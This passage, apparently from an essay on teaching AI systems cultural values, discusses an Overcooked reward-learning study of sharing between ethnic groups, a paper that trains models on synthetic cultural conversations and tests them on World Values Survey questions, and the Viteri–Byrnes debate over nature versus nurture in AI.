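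Each participant controlled a cook in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each soup took three onions and earned 10 points, and a round lasted 60 seconds. A second cook worked in the other half of the kitchen, where the onions were further from the stove, and called for help whenever it was empty-handed and passed the counter between the two halves. Participants could leave an onion for it on the counter, but this took time and so lowered their score. They did not know that a computer controlled the other cook.

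In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21), so many White participants must have shared more than many Latino participants. Heritage may not explain the whole gap, because women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

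Participants then swapped sides for a round, and half of them, chosen at random, played with a computer-controlled cook that gave them onions. When they returned to the easier side, this half shared significantly more than they had at first, while the others hardly changed. A person's generosity toward the next cook thus depended partly on whether they had just received a minute of help, which no description of their background would reveal.

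The program learned only from the first round. Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 sequences, each running from the moment a participant picked up an onion to the moment they put it down, and 476 of these ended with the participant sharing it. The program started with arbitrary rewards and trained an agent to maximise them. It then compared how often the agent and the people were in each situation, and adjusted the rewards:

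`change in reward ∝ people's time in the situation − agent's time in it`

Suppose an onion lies on the shared counter 6% of the time when people play but only 1% of the time when the agent does. The program raises the reward for having an onion there, trains the agent again and repeats the comparison until the agent and the people behave alike.

The researchers trained one agent on each group's behaviour, and two more on sequences in which people always or never shared. With the reward for having onions in one's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other cook having an onion was:

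| Agent's training data | Reward when the other cook has an onion |
|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 |
| White participants | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Always shares | 1 |

The reward for the Latino group is more than three times that for the White group, but Latino participants shared less than twice as many onions per soup as White participants, so these numbers do not directly measure generosity.

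Simple copying would also have made one agent more generous than the other, but an agent that learns rewards can apply them in new situations. Oliveira and colleagues rearranged the kitchen in six ways, some of which made helping easier and others harder. Without further training, the agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more than the other agent did in all six.

A harder test replaced onions with money. At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent with a lower income. Both had unpredictable expenses. The agent received the old reward for its own pot whenever it had money, the old reward for the other cook's onion whenever the other agent had money, and a penalty of 1 if its own money ran out. The agent trained on Latino participants again gave more often.

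Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had nothing, because of how they were rewarded. An agent that runs out loses 2 points per step, which is the reward of 1 it would have received plus the penalty. It gains only 0.27 or 0.08 when the other agent has funds. An agent therefore loses more than it gains by giving away its last unit, but loses little by giving away a spare one.

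The money test is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers specified by hand that an onion corresponds to money. The two agents then differed only in how much reward they got from the other player having money, so it would have been surprising if the one with the higher reward had given less. The test shows that learned rewards can transfer to a new problem, but not that a program can recognise when a new problem calls for them. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have given more money. Generosity within a culture also varies with the situation. Oliveira and colleagues themselves cite research on Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it as part of a local gift-giving tradition.

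The method can pick up habits that people have never written about, which is its main attraction for learning individual values. But the game yielded only about ten sequences per participant, probably too few to learn one person's rewards reliably. Even more observations would not always reveal the reason behind a habit. A program that watched the man who arrives an hour early for every train could infer that he likes to be early. It might then wrongly predict that he will be early for dinner too, because he comes early for trains only out of fear of missing a last train again.

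### Practice conversations written by a model

Most cultural behaviour is harder to record than moves in a game, so Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had a language model simulate social situations. They tried to reproduce two kinds of learning that psychologists distinguish: imitative learning, in which a child copies what others do, and instructed learning, in which someone explains it to the child.

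Llama 3.1 70B played two people with names, ages, jobs and private goals, in settings adapted to each culture, so a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations. Smaller models then learned to imitate each side of the remaining conversations. As a form of instruction, they also learned to state the intention behind each remark and any cultural expectation it reflected. In one example, a speaker shows interest in a colleague's project but stays humble because the colleague is older or has higher status.

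Liu and colleagues tested the models by giving them the backgrounds of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of five countries (Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico) and asking them 44 questions about social values, norms and stereotypes. After training, six of the seven models came closer to the survey's distribution of answers, though some only slightly, and one got slightly worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved most. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's distribution of answers matches the survey's.

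| Training given to Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that matched the respondent's | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.601 |
| Single mathematics questions | 32.9% | 0.590 |
| Conversations about mathematics | 32.6% | 0.582 |
| Intentions only | 31.2% | 0.604 |
| Social conversations only | 34.5% | 0.570 |
| Social conversations and intentions | 39.7% | 0.511 |

The mathematics results suggest that the improvement depended on the social content, not just on extra training. Explanations alone had no effect, but adding them to the conversations made those much more useful. Although the training was entirely in English, the model's accuracy also rose by about 12 points when it answered in the languages of the other four countries.

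However, these conversations are a poor substitute for experience. Llama 3.1 70B had learned from text how people behave in a Suzhou teahouse, so the smaller models learned from another model's account of social life, including its stereotypes. Nobody in the conversations could take offence and correct a mistake. When a different model wrote the conversations, accuracy reached only 34.9%, partly because fewer of them passed the filter and partly because their quality was lower.

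The test also overlaps with the training, because the instructions for the conversations drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which comes from the same survey programme as the test questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from survey findings that reached the smaller models through the conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest using real conversations in future, since members of a culture know it best.

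### Upbringing and innate drives

The heritage speakers' scores suggested that people learn taarof mainly by taking part in it. But what a learner gains from experience also depends on the learner, since a cat in an Iranian household learns no taarof. How much a model could learn from a human upbringing therefore depends on whether it has the traits that let a child learn from one.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with a loving family, playmates and eventually a place in society, and argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, architecture or learning algorithm. One reason is that successful minds may come to resemble each other. Accurate image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves, and Viteri expects something similar with values. To invent modern AI, octopuses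 would first have needed computers, factories and a world economy. Building these requires large-scale cooperation, so Viteri thinks the octopuses would have ended up with reasonably human values.

Even if every successful society has to value cooperation, this argument doesn't explain most of the differences between cultures, which matter for imitating them. Sweden and Japan, for example, both run complex economies, but people there give different answers to questions about religion, family and authority. Viteri also acknowledges that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well, and leaves the link between cooperation and human values for a later essay.

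In a debate with Viteri in the essay's comments, Steven Byrnes replied that a human childhood requires a human kind of learner. He imagines a chess program placed in a loving home, where it wanders around until it finds a chessboard and then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same surroundings as a child but learns nothing from the family. Byrnes argues that children play with each other because an innate drive makes them want to. If programmers give an AI the same drive, much of its character still comes from its design.

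Hunger shows the difference between having a drive and predicting what people say. A child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, while a model trained to predict speech says it when other people would be likely to. Byrnes adds that if the model also had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, which would not help it predict anyone's words.

Viteri answered that an AI could still develop something like motives if it acted in ways that made its surroundings easier to predict. Byrnes gave a counterexample in which the letter A in the training text is followed by B and ten random characters 99.9% of the time, and by a long run of Cs the rest of the time. A model that acted to make later text easier to predict would output C, since everything after it is predictable, whereas a model trained only to predict will output B. Viteri agreed, but had in mind a different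 design that keeps a model's actions separate from its observations. In one version, several models exchange messages, and the honest ones do better because others keep sharing useful information with them. Byrnes doubted that communication makes anyone kind, having known sociopaths who communicated more than most people.

Byrnes also cites studies of twins and adopted children, which find that genes predict personality much better than parenting does, except in cases such as serious abuse or neglect. These studies are limited evidence about culture because they explain why people differ from one another, usually within one society, and a drive that everyone shares doesn't explain any of those differences. They don't suggest that a baby adopted from Tehran to Texas will grow up using taarof. Gopnik rejects the framework of nature versus nurture, according to the summary of a December 2025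 interview on Conversations with Tyler. Viteri ended by narrowing the claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, but where that level lies remains open.

Culture and innate drives could also guide behavior in different situations. On one account, human values are mostly concepts that people learn from language, such as loyalty or fairness. A child hears which actions others call fair, learns to predict these judgments, and then comes to care about fairness because other people reward fair actions and punish unfair ones. Innate drives dominate when someone is hungry or in danger. When basic needs are met, these drives leave many choices open, and people rely on what they learned from their culture about how they should act. This would explain why a conversation or a book can change someone's values, which would be odd if those values were innate.

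Genes are also limited in what they could specify. They can plausibly build a circuit that responds to a face, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place in the brain. But a concept such as cheating on a partner is learned only after birth, and probably does not form in the same place in every brain. People born blind, for example, organise parts of their brains very differently from sighted people, yet they care about others too. It is therefore hard to see how genes could wire in a dislike of cheating directly. More likely, they supply simple rewards and ways of learning, and experience builds values from these. This argument rests on plausibility rather than experiment, and evolution may have found a way round the problem.

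These views lead to different predictions about a model that has only read:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training matters more than design (Viteri) | If the model is capable enough and its text is rich enough, it can come to share human values despite its very different design |
| Children learn through innate drives (Byrnes) | The model can say what people with those drives would say, but has no such drives itself |
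| Values are mostly concepts from language and culture | The model knows people's values in detail, but needs further training before they guide what it does |
| Genes supply only simple rewards and ways of learning | The model doesn't need a built-in list of human values, but text alone lacks the rewards and experiences from which people develop them |

Base models' behaviour best fits the middle two predictions. GPT-3 could summarise Australia's gun law faithfully in one attempt and argue against it in another, so it could express either set of values without consistently favouring one. This doesn't refute Viteri, because Viteri's imagined AI would act and receive responses as well as read.

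To separate the views more clearly, Byrnes proposed testing whether models could invent a language without ever encountering a human one. Deaf people in Nicaragua who had not learned any language developed a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that models starting from random settings could do the same, but Viteri thinks they could if they first trained on difficult problems with checkable answers and then had a way to exchange messages. Neither reports having tried it. If the models succeeded, they would have created a piece of culture without imitating anyone, though they might use it only to solve problems and not to socialize.
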